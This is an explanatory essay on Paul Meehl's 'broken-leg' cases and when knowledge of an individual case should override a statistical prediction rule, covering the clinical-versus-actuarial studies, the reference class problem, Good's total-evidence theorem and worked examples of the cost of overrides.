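# Broken-leg cases: when knowledge of the case should override a statistical rule

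## What is a broken-leg case, and what dispute does it come from?

In a broken-leg case, a statistical rule's prediction is plainly wrong because of a fact the rule does not use. The name comes from an example by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. A researcher who studies leisure has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night, and for a certain professor this Friday it gives a probability of .90. Then the professor's doctor reports that his patient has broken a leg. The probability that the professor will go is now close to zero, but the equation still gives .90 because it has no term for broken legs.

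Meehl used the example to ask when knowledge of a case should override a statistical rule, and he warned that people see such exceptions far too often. The question also comes up in parole hearings, university admissions and medicine, and when researchers extend trend lines to forecast progress in artificial intelligence.

The details of the story vary. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, tells it about a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. In Grove and Meehl (1996), *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Professor X has a .84 probability of going, but he has fractured his femur and is in a hip cast. The exact probability doesn't matter, as long as it is high and the new fact clearly outweighs it.

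In this dispute, a statistical rule is a fixed procedure (a formula, a table or a program) that turns recorded facts into a prediction, based on how past cases turned out. Such a rule can be very simple. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners who came up for parole in Illinois on 21 facts, such as age, offence and whether they had ever held a job, giving one point for each fact that favoured success. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with 16 points or more offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

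Clinical judgment is a prediction that a person makes by weighing the facts in their head. The word "clinical" reflects Meehl's profession, but the term covers predictions by parole boards and admissions deans as well as therapists. An override is a decision to replace the rule's prediction with one's own in a particular case, knowing the rule's prediction. If a counsellor makes a different prediction without having seen the rule's, that is a disagreement but not an override, and most of the research in this section concerns disagreements of this kind.

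### The quarrel over the single case

In the 1940s many psychologists doubted that statistics about groups had any bearing on individuals. Gordon Allport gave the doubt its best-known form in 1942. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, the delinquent will either offend again or not, and the causes lie in his own life rather than in population frequencies. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the same complaint in medicine by arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is worthless too, since it also consists of other people's cases.

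Grove and Meehl use an example with two revolvers to show that probabilities matter even for a single decision. A prisoner must play Russian roulette once and may choose between a gun with one live round in six chambers and a gun with five. He has an excellent reason to pick the first gun, even though he will play only once and his luck can't average out over many trials.

Grove and Meehl think the defenders of case-by-case judgment have one good objection. Some facts are so rare that nobody building a rule would include them, yet so important that they should outweigh even a strong statistical probability. Although each may be rare, there may be a great many of them, and together they could affect a sizable share of cases. The broken leg is an example of such a fact. Grove and Meehl fully accept that the researcher should drop the forecast for Professor X. They dispute how far the same permission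 extends to a parole board that senses something special about a prisoner, where both the fact and its effect are far less certain.

### What Meehl asked in 1954

Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which grew out of lectures from 1947, distinguishes the kind of data used in a prediction from the way the data are combined. Participants in the dispute had confused the two. A psychologist can enter test scores into an equation or look them over and form an impression. The same choice exists for interview notes, life histories and a nurse's remark that a patient is withdrawn. A statistical rule can therefore use a clinician's ratings.

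Wittman's 1941 scale, which predicted how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock, did this. It combined 30 items that staff rated from social histories and psychiatric examinations. Some items required a lot of interpretation, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. According to Grove and Meehl's figures from her study, the scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists. For the 139 patients who did not improve, the scale was right in 85% of cases and the psychiatrists in 49%. The psychiatrists did worse even though a staff meeting also judged the outcomes, which probably favored their predictions.

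A smaller study in Meehl's book shows more clearly that people can notice useful information and still fail to combine it into a valid prediction. Skilled readers of case files rated particular factors from a client's first interview, and a crude index of those ratings correlated .52 with the client's later progress in a fresh sample of 47 cases, according to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The same readers also predicted progress directly from the same interviews, but those predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

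Meehl separated the data used in a prediction from the method of combining them, so he could ask a question narrow enough to test. Given the same facts about a person and a short list of possible outcomes, does the rule or the expert predict better over many cases? He left open-ended questions to clinicians and never proposed to do away with clinicians, though readers often thought he had.

A fair comparison between an expert and a statistical rule gives both the same data and has them predict for the same people. If the expert can answer "doubtful" in hard cases while the rule has to answer every time, the expert's hit rate will be too high. The comparison also needs new cases, because an equation fits chance features of the group it was derived from and looks more accurate there than it is. The case readers' index, for instance, correlated .62 with progress in the original sample but .52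 in the new one.

When both sides have the same data, the rule has an advantage that Recht derives from decision theory. Cases can be sorted into groups whose recorded facts, *x*, are identical, with *q* as the share of a group for whom the event happens. A forecaster who has only *x* must give everyone in the group the same probability, *p*. The Brier score of these forecasts is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the lowest comes from setting *p* = *q*, the plain frequency. If a group goes to the cinema 90 times in 100, a forecast of .9 scores .09 on average, while .8 or 1.0 scores .10. Insight into the individual cannot improve on this, because two people with identical records must get identical forecasts.

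Recht argues that the contest is a rigged game, because anyone who agrees to score predictions by their average has already settled that a statistical procedure is best. He adds that the people affected by a decision may care about things that no average captures. That is a fair complaint about how institutions decide, but it does not address who predicts more accurately.

The proof has two limits. A real rule has to estimate *q* from past cases, and it will go wrong if the new cases differ from the old. More importantly here, the proof applies only to forecasters who use nothing but *x*, and the broken leg is a fact outside *x*. A person who knows about it can therefore predict better than the best possible rule based on *x*, but only studies can show whether experts actually do.

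### How the comparisons came out

Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strictly one sorts them. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the expert or better. Grove and Meehl explain that the exception, a study by Hovey and Stauffacher, had inflated test statistics and that Meehl should have scored it as a tie.

The studies were modest. In Sarbin's, a clerk used an equation with two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score, to predict the first-term grades of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota. The counsellors had both numbers, along with further test scores, an eight-page form from the student and an interview. The equation's predictions correlated .45 with the men's grades and .70 with the women's; the counsellors' correlated .35 and .69. Meehl called this a draw in 1954, but Grove and Meehl later described the gap for the men as significant.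 Melton compared fourteen counsellors with a similar equation on 543 freshmen. Eleven were less accurate than the equation and three were more accurate, though not significantly. Knowing the equation's predictions did not make the counsellors more accurate than the equation. At Harvard in 1936, one of three members of the freshman dean's office predicted better than the formula on 100 students, but again not significantly.

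The results of Burgess's parole study are less clear than its reputation suggests. On Meehl's reading, two prison psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, against 76% for the tally of points. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the tally. The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases. Recht uses a cut-off of ten favourable points and reports that the tally was right 86% of the time for success and 51% for failure, so the rule's lead over the better psychiatrist depends on the cut-off.

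Meehl thought it was too early for a sweeping generalisation, because nearly every study predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, and he knew little about how good the clinicians were.

A larger review came in 2000, when Grove, Zald and colleagues published a meta-analysis that included any English-language study since the 1920s comparing human judgment with a mechanical procedure for predicting health or behaviour. Grove and Meehl had already summarised it in 1996. The meta-analysis covers 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons, and the judges range from people with no experience to medical specialists. A study counted for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between hit rates of 50% and 60%. Of the 136 studies, 64 favoured the rule, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the expert. Recht gives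 the shares as 46%, 48% and just under 6%, which differs from these counts by about one study.

Almost half of the studies were ties, but the case for the rule is stronger than that suggests, for two reasons. In most of the studies the expert had all the information the rule had and more, and in none did the rule have more than the expert. So the experts had the chance to spot broken legs, but whatever they spotted was not enough to put them ahead. Rules are also cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision, though his estimate was for only one setting.

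The 8 studies that favoured the expert had nothing obvious in common, which disappointed Grove and Meehl, who had hoped to find areas where experts do better. They attributed these results to chance and to the experts' extra information. The latter explanation matters for broken-leg cases because it allows that extra facts sometimes help. Experience and professional training made little or no difference.

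*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall. In its strictest sample, of 48 effect sizes, the advantage was 13%. According to Recht, 52% of these 48 favoured the rule, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured the clinician. The broader review also favoured statistical methods, though a slightly smaller share of its results favoured the experts.

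These are still the standard tallies, and Recht, writing in 2025, relies on both and on no later one. The evidence looks less one-sided in medical diagnosis, where rules have rarely beaten doctors' own judgment in the few direct comparisons. Much of the difference probably comes from how readily doctors and rules each classify a patient as ill.

### Why "use both" is no answer

Professionals often respond to these findings by saying that they use both methods and that the two complement each other. This is true and harmless in research, where researchers use clinical experience to decide what to measure and can add a term to the formula for a fact that experts have found useful.

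Grove and Meehl imagine an equation that predicts that Jones will do well in dental school and a dean's committee that looks at the same facts and predicts that he will do badly. The school cannot both admit Jones and reject him, so a compromise between the two methods does not help it decide. Grove and Meehl compare wanting a compromise to a joke by the statistician Maurice Kendall in which well-meaning citizens hear that some people think the earth turns one way and some the other, and suggest that it may do a little of each.

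Averaging two probabilities is one way of combining the evidence, and someone would have to check whether it predicts better than the rule alone. It would be absurd for Professor X, because the average of .90 and nearly zero is about .45, and a man in a hip cast has almost no chance of going to the cinema.

The choice between following the rule and following the expert matters only when they disagree. Some of these disagreements will be broken-leg cases, and others will be false exceptions, which someone mistakes for broken-leg cases even though the rule would have predicted better. The person who has to tell them apart before the outcome is known is usually the same expert whose unaided predictions, in most of these studies, were no better than the rule's.

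## What makes a broken leg a good reason to drop the forecast?

In a 1957 paper, Meehl named four features that make the broken leg a good reason to drop the forecast. A broken leg is an objective fact, and its link to the outcome is almost perfect. It does not interact with the rule's other variables, so it keeps people at home whatever their age, job or love of films. The step from the fact to the prediction also does not depend on a doubtful theory.

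Meehl contrasted the professor with a patient, Jones, to whom a statistical rule gives a .75 probability of a certain outcome. Suppose the outcome is that Jones completes a course of psychotherapy. His clinician thinks Jones has a "mother problem" and therefore wants to predict that he will drop out. The clinician may be right, but the mother problem differs from the broken leg on all four points.

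Anyone can see that a man is in a hip cast, and Grove and Meehl put the reliability of such an observation close to perfect. A clinician, however, infers that Jones has a mother problem from what he talks about, what he leaves out and how he behaves in the room. Another clinician could listen to the same hour and infer something else. The case readers in Meehl's 1954 book disagreed in this way about the progress of the same clients.

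The link to the outcome is also much weaker. Almost nobody in a hip cast goes to the cinema, but many people with a painful relationship to their mother finish their treatment, and some may stay in it for that reason. Links as strong as the broken leg's are rare in psychology. Grove and Meehl think one would have to imagine bizarre situations to find any, such as predicting that a person who repeatedly scores 75 on IQ tests will not earn a doctorate in theoretical physics.

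Interactions with other factors make the effect of a mother problem even harder to judge. The problem may matter if Jones's therapist is an older woman but not if he is a young man. It may make patients who live with their parents more likely to drop out, but those who live alone more likely to stay. A clinician who knows only that mother problems increase dropout on average does not know how one will affect a patient of Jones's age and history, with Jones's therapist.

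Predicting that someone in a cast will spend the evening at home requires no theory beyond the knowledge that people walk on their legs, which Grove and Meehl point out is accepted by people of any training or ideology. To predict that Jones will drop out because he has a mother problem, a clinician needs something like the psychoanalytic idea that patients come to treat the therapist as they once treated a parent, plus a guess about how Jones will then react. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) complained that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology are usually neither refuted nor corroborated, but fade away as people lose interest. If he was right, a clinician who relies on such a theory often can't find out whether it has ever passed a serious test.

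### Using a fact without a table

The researcher has no more data on broken legs and cinemas than the clinician has on mother problems and therapy, and someone might object on those grounds. If one person in 1,000 has a leg in plaster on a given evening, a researcher who surveys 500 people has about a 61% chance of finding none. To find fifty, he would need to survey about 50,000 people, and nobody will fund a leisure study of that size.

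Meehl replies that the researcher does not need the table, because a broken leg belongs to a wider class with known effects. It is one of many immobilising injuries and illnesses, and going to the cinema is one of many outings that require moving about. Everyone has seen such injuries keep people from such outings, as when someone with a slipped disc misses a wedding or a player with a torn ligament misses a match. Grove and Meehl stress that this experience is universal and not specific to films, which is why it applies to a question nobody has studied.

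He tested this account by imagining a strange culture in which people in casts do go to the cinema. A researcher who knew the custom should leave the forecast roughly where it was, even though the professor's leg is broken. The inference therefore depends on what people with such injuries usually do. When the researcher drops the .90, he is still reasoning statistically, from a second body of experience that is informal but very large, rather than from special insight into the professor. That experience is far more relevant to this Friday than the equation is.

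Jones's clinician could try the same approach, but he would have to decide which wider class the mother problem belongs to. The many candidates include conflicts with a parent, trouble with authority, and dependence on other people. Patients in one of these classes may drop out more often than average, and patients in another less often. Even after choosing a class, he would need to know how its members have fared in therapy, which he can't learn from common experience.

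### How far the forecast should move

The difference between the professor and Jones is one of degree, and a short formula measures it. Let *p* be the rule's figure, *r* the chance that the new fact is true, and *q* the chance of the outcome if it is true. Then:

revised chance = *r*·*q* + (1 − *r*)·*p*

The forecaster should use *q* if the fact is true and the rule's figure if it is false. The formula weights the two figures by the chance that each applies.

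For the professor, *p* is .90. Suppose that such a doctor's report is true 99 times in 100 and wrong once because of a mix-up of names, and that 2 in 100 people with a broken leg still go to the cinema. The revised chance is .99 × .02 + .01 × .90, or about .03, so the forecast changes from yes to no.

For Jones, *p* is .75. Suppose the clinician is 60% sure that Jones has the mother problem, and that 40% of patients who have it finish their treatment. The revised chance that Jones will finish is .6 × .4 + .4 × .75, or .54. This is 21 points below the original forecast, but Jones is still more likely than not to finish.

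These values of *r* and *q* are only illustrations, so it helps to vary them.

| Case | *p* | *r* | *q* | Revised chance | Does the prediction change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg, doctor's report | .90 | .99 | .02 | .03 | Yes |
| Broken leg, rumour as likely false as true | .90 | .50 | .02 | .46 | Yes, just |
| Jones, clinician 60% sure | .75 | .60 | .40 | .54 | No |
| Jones, clinician certain | .75 | 1.00 | .40 | .40 | Yes |
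| Jones, clinician certain, weaker effect | .75 | 1.00 | .65 | .65 | No |

Even a rumour of the broken leg, with an even chance of being false, is enough to change the forecast because the link is so strong. When the link is weaker, the clinician needs to be surer of the fact, and sometimes even certainty isn't enough. With *q* at .40, the clinician has to be more than 71% sure of the mother problem before Jones's chance falls below one half. With *q* at .65, his chance stays above one half even if the clinician is certain.

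A cut-off of one half is right only when the two possible mistakes are equally bad. A clinic with a long waiting list might accept only patients with at least a .60 chance of finishing, so it would accept Jones at .75 but not at .54. A fact may therefore change the decision without changing the prediction that he will finish.

The formula is an approximation that works for rare facts. The rule's figure is an average over everyone with the same record, including those to whom the new fact applies. If one person in 1,000 has a broken leg, the figure for everybody else is .901 instead of .900, which makes no practical difference. The difference matters a good deal when the fact is common. Suppose that 30% of patients with Jones's record have a mother problem and that 40% of those finish. For the overall figure to be .75, 90% of the patients without a mother problem must finish. The clinician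 should therefore use .90 for the possibility that he is wrong about Jones. If the chance that he is right is .6, the revised chance that Jones finishes is .6 × .4 + .4 × .9, or .60.

A clinician who thinks Jones is no more likely than other such patients to have a mother problem should not change the forecast, because the rule's figure already accounts for the usual rate of such problems. Only the extra suspicion about Jones is new information. With *r* at .3, the corrected calculation again gives exactly .75, while the short formula gives about .65.

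### Which group does Jones belong to?

To use the formula, a forecaster needs a value for *q*, which is a frequency in some group of people. The group whose past frequency the forecaster uses as the probability for the current case is called the reference class. Every person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem.

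In 1938, Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who understood probability as frequency, gave the example of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, which the blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces. To estimate the probability of the man's death, we could look at deaths among men of forty or among people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought it obvious that we should use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics".

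Grove and Meehl use Meehl himself, then 75, to show how narrowing the class changes the figure. An actuary would start from the death rate of white men of that age. Meehl had a heart valve damaged by rheumatic fever, which raises the figure. He was not overweight, walked five miles a day and had given up smoking, which lowers it. His enlarged left ventricle raises it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for its class, so Meehl had a different probability of dying that year for each class he was put in.

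Narrowing the class by adding facts soon leaves too few people in each class to support a forecast. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 classes. With Burgess's records of 3,000 parolees, that would have left about three men per class. Twenty-one facts would have produced more than two million classes, nearly all of them empty. Burgess avoided this by adding up points, so he didn't need a group of men who agreed on all 21 facts. Adding points assumes that a steady job counts in a man's favour by the same amount whatever else is in his record. This is Meehl's condition about interactions, applied to the facts within the rule.

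Grove and Meehl also object to Reichenbach's advice because reliability comes in degrees. Suppose that 75% of 3,000 patients with Jones's record finished their treatment, but 60% of the 30 among them with a diagnosed mother problem did. The smaller group resembles Jones more closely, but a share based on 30 people has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the true figure could easily lie anywhere between 42% and 78%. Reichenbach's advice does not settle whether 30 patients are enough. In practice, insurance companies lean towards the larger group. Grove and Meehl report that they follow a strong actuarial finding when an examining physician's recommendation goes against it.

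The professor's case raises another problem for the advice. Figures show that people with his habits go to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, and we know from general experience that people in hip casts hardly ever go. Neither group contains the other, and nobody has figures for people who belong to both. According to *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, many philosophers agree with Reichenbach that no inference is possible in this situation. The paper argues that a reasonable conclusion often is possible, and the broken leg is surely an example.

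A frequency near zero in a whole group limits how high the frequency can be in any sizeable subgroup. Suppose that 2% of all people in hip casts go to the cinema on a given Friday, and that a tenth of people in hip casts share the professor's habits. Even if all the cinema-goers belonged to that tenth, only 20% of that tenth would go. A frequency of 40% sets no such limit. If one in ten patients with a mother problem resembles Jones, all or none of those patients could finish, and the overall rate could still be 40%. A near-perfect link is valuable in large part because it holds for the individual even when nobody has studied people quite like him.

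### The clinician's best defence

A clinician can answer that talk of groups misses what he means by probability. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave that answer a respectable form in *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955), where he separated two concepts that share the name. Statistical probability is the frequency of something in a reference class. Inductive probability is the support that a body of evidence gives to a hypothesis. If the support is .75, a person with that evidence and no other relevant evidence would be unreasonable to bet on the hypothesis at odds higher than three to one.

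Carnap gives the example of a juror who thinks the defendant is very probably innocent. The trial evidence may fit nobody else in the world, so the juror can't be reporting how many people in a group are innocent. Inductive probability also depends on what a person knows. The chance of an ace is one in six for someone who knows only that a die is a cube, but higher for someone who also knows that a weight inside the die favours the ace.

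The clinician can accept that 75% of patients with Jones's record finish their treatment and still deny that .75 is the right probability for him to assign after ten hours of talking with Jones. Carnap held that ordinary judgments of probability rest on all the relevant information the speaker has. By that standard, the clinician would be wrong to leave out the mother problem merely because the rule doesn't include it.

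This is a good defence of using extra evidence, but it does not provide a probability. In Carnap's own example, someone draws three balls from an urn of black and white balls and gets black, white, black. If all sixteen possible sequences of four balls were equally probable at the start, the probability that the fourth ball is black is 1/2. Carnap also describes another consistent method, which starts from different probabilities and gives 3/5. For Jones, nobody can list the possibilities or assign their starting probabilities, so in practice "the inductive probability on my evidence" is whatever figure the clinician finds convincing.

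The defence still leaves the clinician to choose a reference class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that offers real guidance. These include frequency theories, accounts like Carnap's that treat probability as a logical relation, and accounts that treat it as a tendency in things or as a degree of belief. Some versions seem to escape the problem, such as one that permits any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another, but Hájek objects that they leave it unclear why anyone should let probability guide their decisions.

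Hájek proposes that all probabilities are fundamentally conditional. On this view, Jones has one chance of finishing given his test scores and another given his scores and a mother problem, but no chance independent of such conditions. This removes the puzzle about which figure is the true one, though Hájek concedes that it leaves open which one a person should act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts Hájek's result and concludes that the important question is which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief, not which interpretation of probability to choose.

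A clinician can't reject the rule's .75 on the popular ground that it depends on how someone chose to group the patients, because his own .40 also depends on a grouping, usually one he has not written down. Meehl's four features pick out cases in which the choice of grouping hardly matters, though they don't solve the philosophical problem of how to choose one. The professor stays in on Friday whether we class him with people in casts, people with broken thighs or people just home from hospital.

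### Facts that fall short

Some facts have several of the four features but still give no good reason to drop the forecast. Grove and Meehl remark that the cinema equation would ideally include some of the professor's own past behaviour. Suppose it does, and a new colleague learns that he has used a wheelchair for ten years. The fact is objective, and the colleague might well class it as an immobilising condition. But the professor has gone to the cinema in that wheelchair on most Fridays, so his record already reflects any effect it has, and anyone who lowers the forecast counts that effect twice. This objection does not apply to the broken leg, which happened a few days ago and has not yet affected the record.

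Double counting is harder to notice when the rule captures a fact through a proxy, a recorded variable that partly stands in for one the rule leaves out. The counsellors in Sarbin's Minnesota study could see from a student's form whether he had a quiet place to study. The equation had no term for that, but it included his high school rank, which a noisy home would already have lowered.

Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose that 85% of high-ranking students and 55% of low-ranking students pass their first term, whether or not they have a quiet room. Suppose also that 70% of students with a quiet room have a high rank, compared with 30% of those without. Then 76% of students with a quiet room pass, compared with 64% of those without. This twelve-point gap is real, but a counsellor who subtracts it for a high-ranking student with a noisy home will forecast a 73% chance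 of passing when the right figure is 85%.

In the revision formula, then, *q* has to come from people who have the new fact and for whom the rule gives the same prediction. Comparing everyone who has the fact with everyone who doesn't will often exaggerate its effect. But if the student's family moved to a noisy flat only last week, his rank can't reflect the move, so the counsellor has a reason to adjust the forecast.

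Rare facts with moderate effects raise a different problem, because it is hard to measure those effects precisely enough to justify changing the prediction. Suppose the professor has an unusual ear infection and 75% of people like him would still go to the cinema with one. The doctor is certain of the diagnosis and the equation has no term for it, but the forecast only falls from .90 to .75. The infection could change the prediction if the rule's figure were already close to the cut-off, but then a small error in *q* would change it too. Distinguishing a true rate of .65 from one of .75 requires data on about 90 people with the infection, and if one person in 1,000 has it, that means records on about 90,000 people. The broken leg doesn't require such precision, because any *q* between zero and .40 leads to the same prediction.

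Facts of this sort are also easy to find. If there are 200 of them, unrelated to each other and each present in one person in 1,000, about 18% of people will have at least one. They also support opposing predictions, as they did in Meehl's own medical history. A doctor would have been too pessimistic about him after noticing only the damaged valve, and too optimistic after noticing only the five-mile walks.

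The last difficulty arises when people agree on the fact but disagree about its effect. Suppose a parole board learns that a prisoner, to whom the rule gives a .70 chance of staying out of trouble, has just become a father. Half the members believe a child will steady him and raise the chance to .85. The other half expect him to return to burglary because he needs money, and they lower it to .55. The birth certificate leaves almost no doubt about the fact, so *r* is practically 1 and the revised chance is simply *q*, which is what the members disagree about. If they average their figures, they are back at .70. To do better, they would have to find out how new fathers with similar scores have fared after release.

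## How can it be rational to ignore a relevant fact?

Suppose a clinician has good grounds to think that Jones has a mother problem but still gives the rule's prediction unchanged. The clinician seems to violate the principle of total evidence, which is that people should use everything they know when they judge how probable something is. Carnap set out the principle in 1950. In the philosopher Schurz's version, a person's actual probability for a hypothesis H should equal P(H|E), the probability of H given E, where E is all the person's evidence. For a prediction about one individual, the principle coincides with Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest reference class.

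People often break the principle of total evidence for convenience. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, observed that we forecast the weather without listing our evidence, and that statisticians often leave out some of their data because using all of it would be too unwieldy. But saving effort can't excuse the clinician, who already knows the fact and could use it without extra effort.

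Leaving facts out can also make very little difference to accuracy. Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, describe a rule that predicts whether couples will call themselves happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they make love. In records from 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy couples fought more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. The rule ignores money, in-laws and everything else a marriage counsellor would ask about, but two later studies also found it reliable. It was right about 40 of the 42 couples, so further facts could not have improved it much, and a counsellor who used them could easily have done worse.

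### Good's theorem and the person who overreacts

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note that seems to show that a clinician is never justified in ignoring a relevant fact. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less, if each correctly reflects its own evidence. Good answered by looking at the decisions people make with their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to forerunners of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

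Good compared two ways of making a choice. A person can choose an act now, or can first learn, at no cost, which of several possible facts is true and then choose from the same acts. Good assumed that people pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that they update by conditionalization: after learning E, their new probability for anything is their old probability for it given E. It follows that:

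sum over all E of P(E) × (highest expected utility given E) ≥ highest expected utility now

Whatever the person learns, they can still choose the act that looked best beforehand, so the best act given the new fact is at least as good. This holds for every fact they might learn, so on average learning first is at least as good as acting without learning. It is strictly better unless one act is best whatever the person learns.

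Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so it loses 50 cents on average, and it is sensible not to bet. But if one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain and the other has a 3/4 chance in sunshine, someone who first hears an accurate weather forecast can bet on the favored horse and expect to gain 25 cents.

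Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, notes that Good's own question was whether to discount evidence one already has. The clinician therefore can't object that the theorem is only about gathering new evidence and he already knows about Jones. Graves also extends the proof to uncertain evidence, so the theorem applies even though the clinician is only 60% sure of the mother problem. He should give his suspicion the weight it deserves, as the revision formula does.

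Neth shows that the proof requires people to be certain in advance that they will update correctly, and few people can reasonably be certain of that. Psychologists have found that people neglect base rates and expect tails after a run of heads. Someone who knows of these findings should accept that they might make similar mistakes.

In Neth's main example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin that may be biased. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large one wins $2 or loses $10. Before the first toss she has no reason to favour either side, so she expects no gain from any bet. If the first toss is heads, the chance of a second head rises to 2/3. On average, the small bet on heads then gains 33 cents and the large one loses $2.

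Ann thinks she might overreact to the first toss and become so sure of another head that she makes the large bet. (Neth puts her confidence at .9, but the two bets look equally good to her at that level, so she has to be slightly surer.) If the chance that she overreacts is *e*, seeing the first toss is worth (1 − *e*)/3 − 2*e* dollars to her. This is negative when *e* is greater than 1/7, or about 14%, so she should then refuse to look.

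The first toss is relevant, and Ann would be right to move from 1/2 to 2/3, but moving too far does harm. A clinician makes the same mistake if he is certain of the mother problem and thinks 40% of patients like Jones finish their treatment when the true figure is 65%. He changes a prediction he should have kept, and would have done better knowing nothing about Jones's mother.

Neth thinks this explains some common precautions. A teacher who knows that George got an A for his last paper may give that too much weight when marking the next one, which is why many teachers mark without seeing names. A patient may refuse a blood test because a small rise within the normal range could look like a trend and lead to unnecessary treatment.

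Job and admissions interviews are a good example of extra information that makes predictions worse. Bishop and Trout cite several studies in which people who had a candidate's file and also held an unstructured interview predicted less accurately than people who had only the file. An interview surely reveals something relevant, and an ideal reasoner would predict at least as well with it as without it.

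Neth's solution does not quite fit the clinician, who can't refuse to learn something he already knows. But he can decide beforehand which kinds of facts he will act on. He has to decide then because, once he has given a fact too much weight, the override will seem right to him. Neth compares Ann to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens.

The clinician's restraint can also be consistent with the principle of total evidence, because his evidence includes his own record. If he has often felt sure that a patient was an exception and has usually been wrong, that is relevant evidence about Jones, and it may justify staying with the rule. He would then be using all his evidence, although his prediction would be the same as if he had ignored the mother problem.

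### Judging the policy instead of the single override

The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout have made the fullest case for judging overrides as a policy. In their experience, experts admit that a rule will be right more often than they are in the long run, but then reject its prediction for the case in front of them. An expert who does this whenever a case seems special loses the advantage he admits the rule has, because the long run consists of such cases. Bishop and Trout therefore ask how accurate people are when they override a rule whenever it seems justified to them. In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (2002), they say that people who are allowed to override a rule identify more broken-leg cases than there are.

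One reason to ignore a relevant fact is that people are overconfident about their own judgment. Bishop and Trout cite an experiment in which people judged which causes of death were most frequent and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85 to 90% of the time. A parole board that overrides the rule only when it feels sure may therefore be much less accurate than it thinks.

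People also invent causes too easily. Bishop and Trout give the example of "muscle cars" such as Mustangs and Camaros, which sell best in the southeastern United States. The typical buyer also enjoys wok cooking and oat-bran cereal, uses a fax machine and buys flowers for special events, habits that fit poorly with the tempting explanation that stock-car racing and rural poverty drive the sales. A clinician who explains in the same way why Jones will drop out may mistake the resulting feeling of understanding for evidence that the rule doesn't apply.

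Experience often fails to correct these errors. A philosopher who has interviewed candidates for years may look at his excellent colleagues and conclude that he interviews well. He can't see the colleagues his department would have hired from the files alone, who might have been better still. Parole boards have a similar problem, because they never learn how the prisoners they kept in would have behaved outside. Even when people learn that they were wrong, they may explain it away. In one study, people who bet on football talked more about their losses than their wins, but they blamed the losses on flukes.

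### What false alarms cost

A judge who is good at spotting exceptions can still do harm by overriding the rule. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases are exceptions, in which the rule is wrong and the judge would be right. In the other 990, the rule's yes-or-no predictions are right 75% of the time. The judge flags 9 of the 10 exceptions but also mistakenly flags 5% of the other cases.

Five per cent of 990 is about 50, so the judge flags about 59 cases, and only 9 of them, or 15%, are real exceptions. If the judge overrides the rule in every flagged case, the 9 real exceptions turn from errors into correct predictions. Among the 50 false alarms, the rule would have been right in about 37 and wrong in about 12, so reversing its predictions causes a net loss of about 25 correct predictions. The judge therefore gets about 16 more cases wrong than the rule would have.

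Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. Even if the judge found all ten exceptions, the overrides would still lose about 15 more correct predictions than they gained. Each additional percentage point in the false-alarm rate means about five fewer correct predictions, so a judge who spots nine exceptions breaks even at a rate of about 1.8%. At that rate the judge raises 18 false alarms, so one flag in three is real.

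The result depends on the other numbers too. In the table, the judge always spots 90% of the real exceptions.

| Real exceptions per 1,000 cases | False-alarm rate | Rule's accuracy on other cases | Share of flags that are real | Change in correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 75% | 15% | −16 |
| 10 | 1% | 75% | 48% | +4 |
| 50 | 5% | 75% | 49% | +21 |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 15% | −1 |
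| 10 | 5% | 90% | 15% | −31 |

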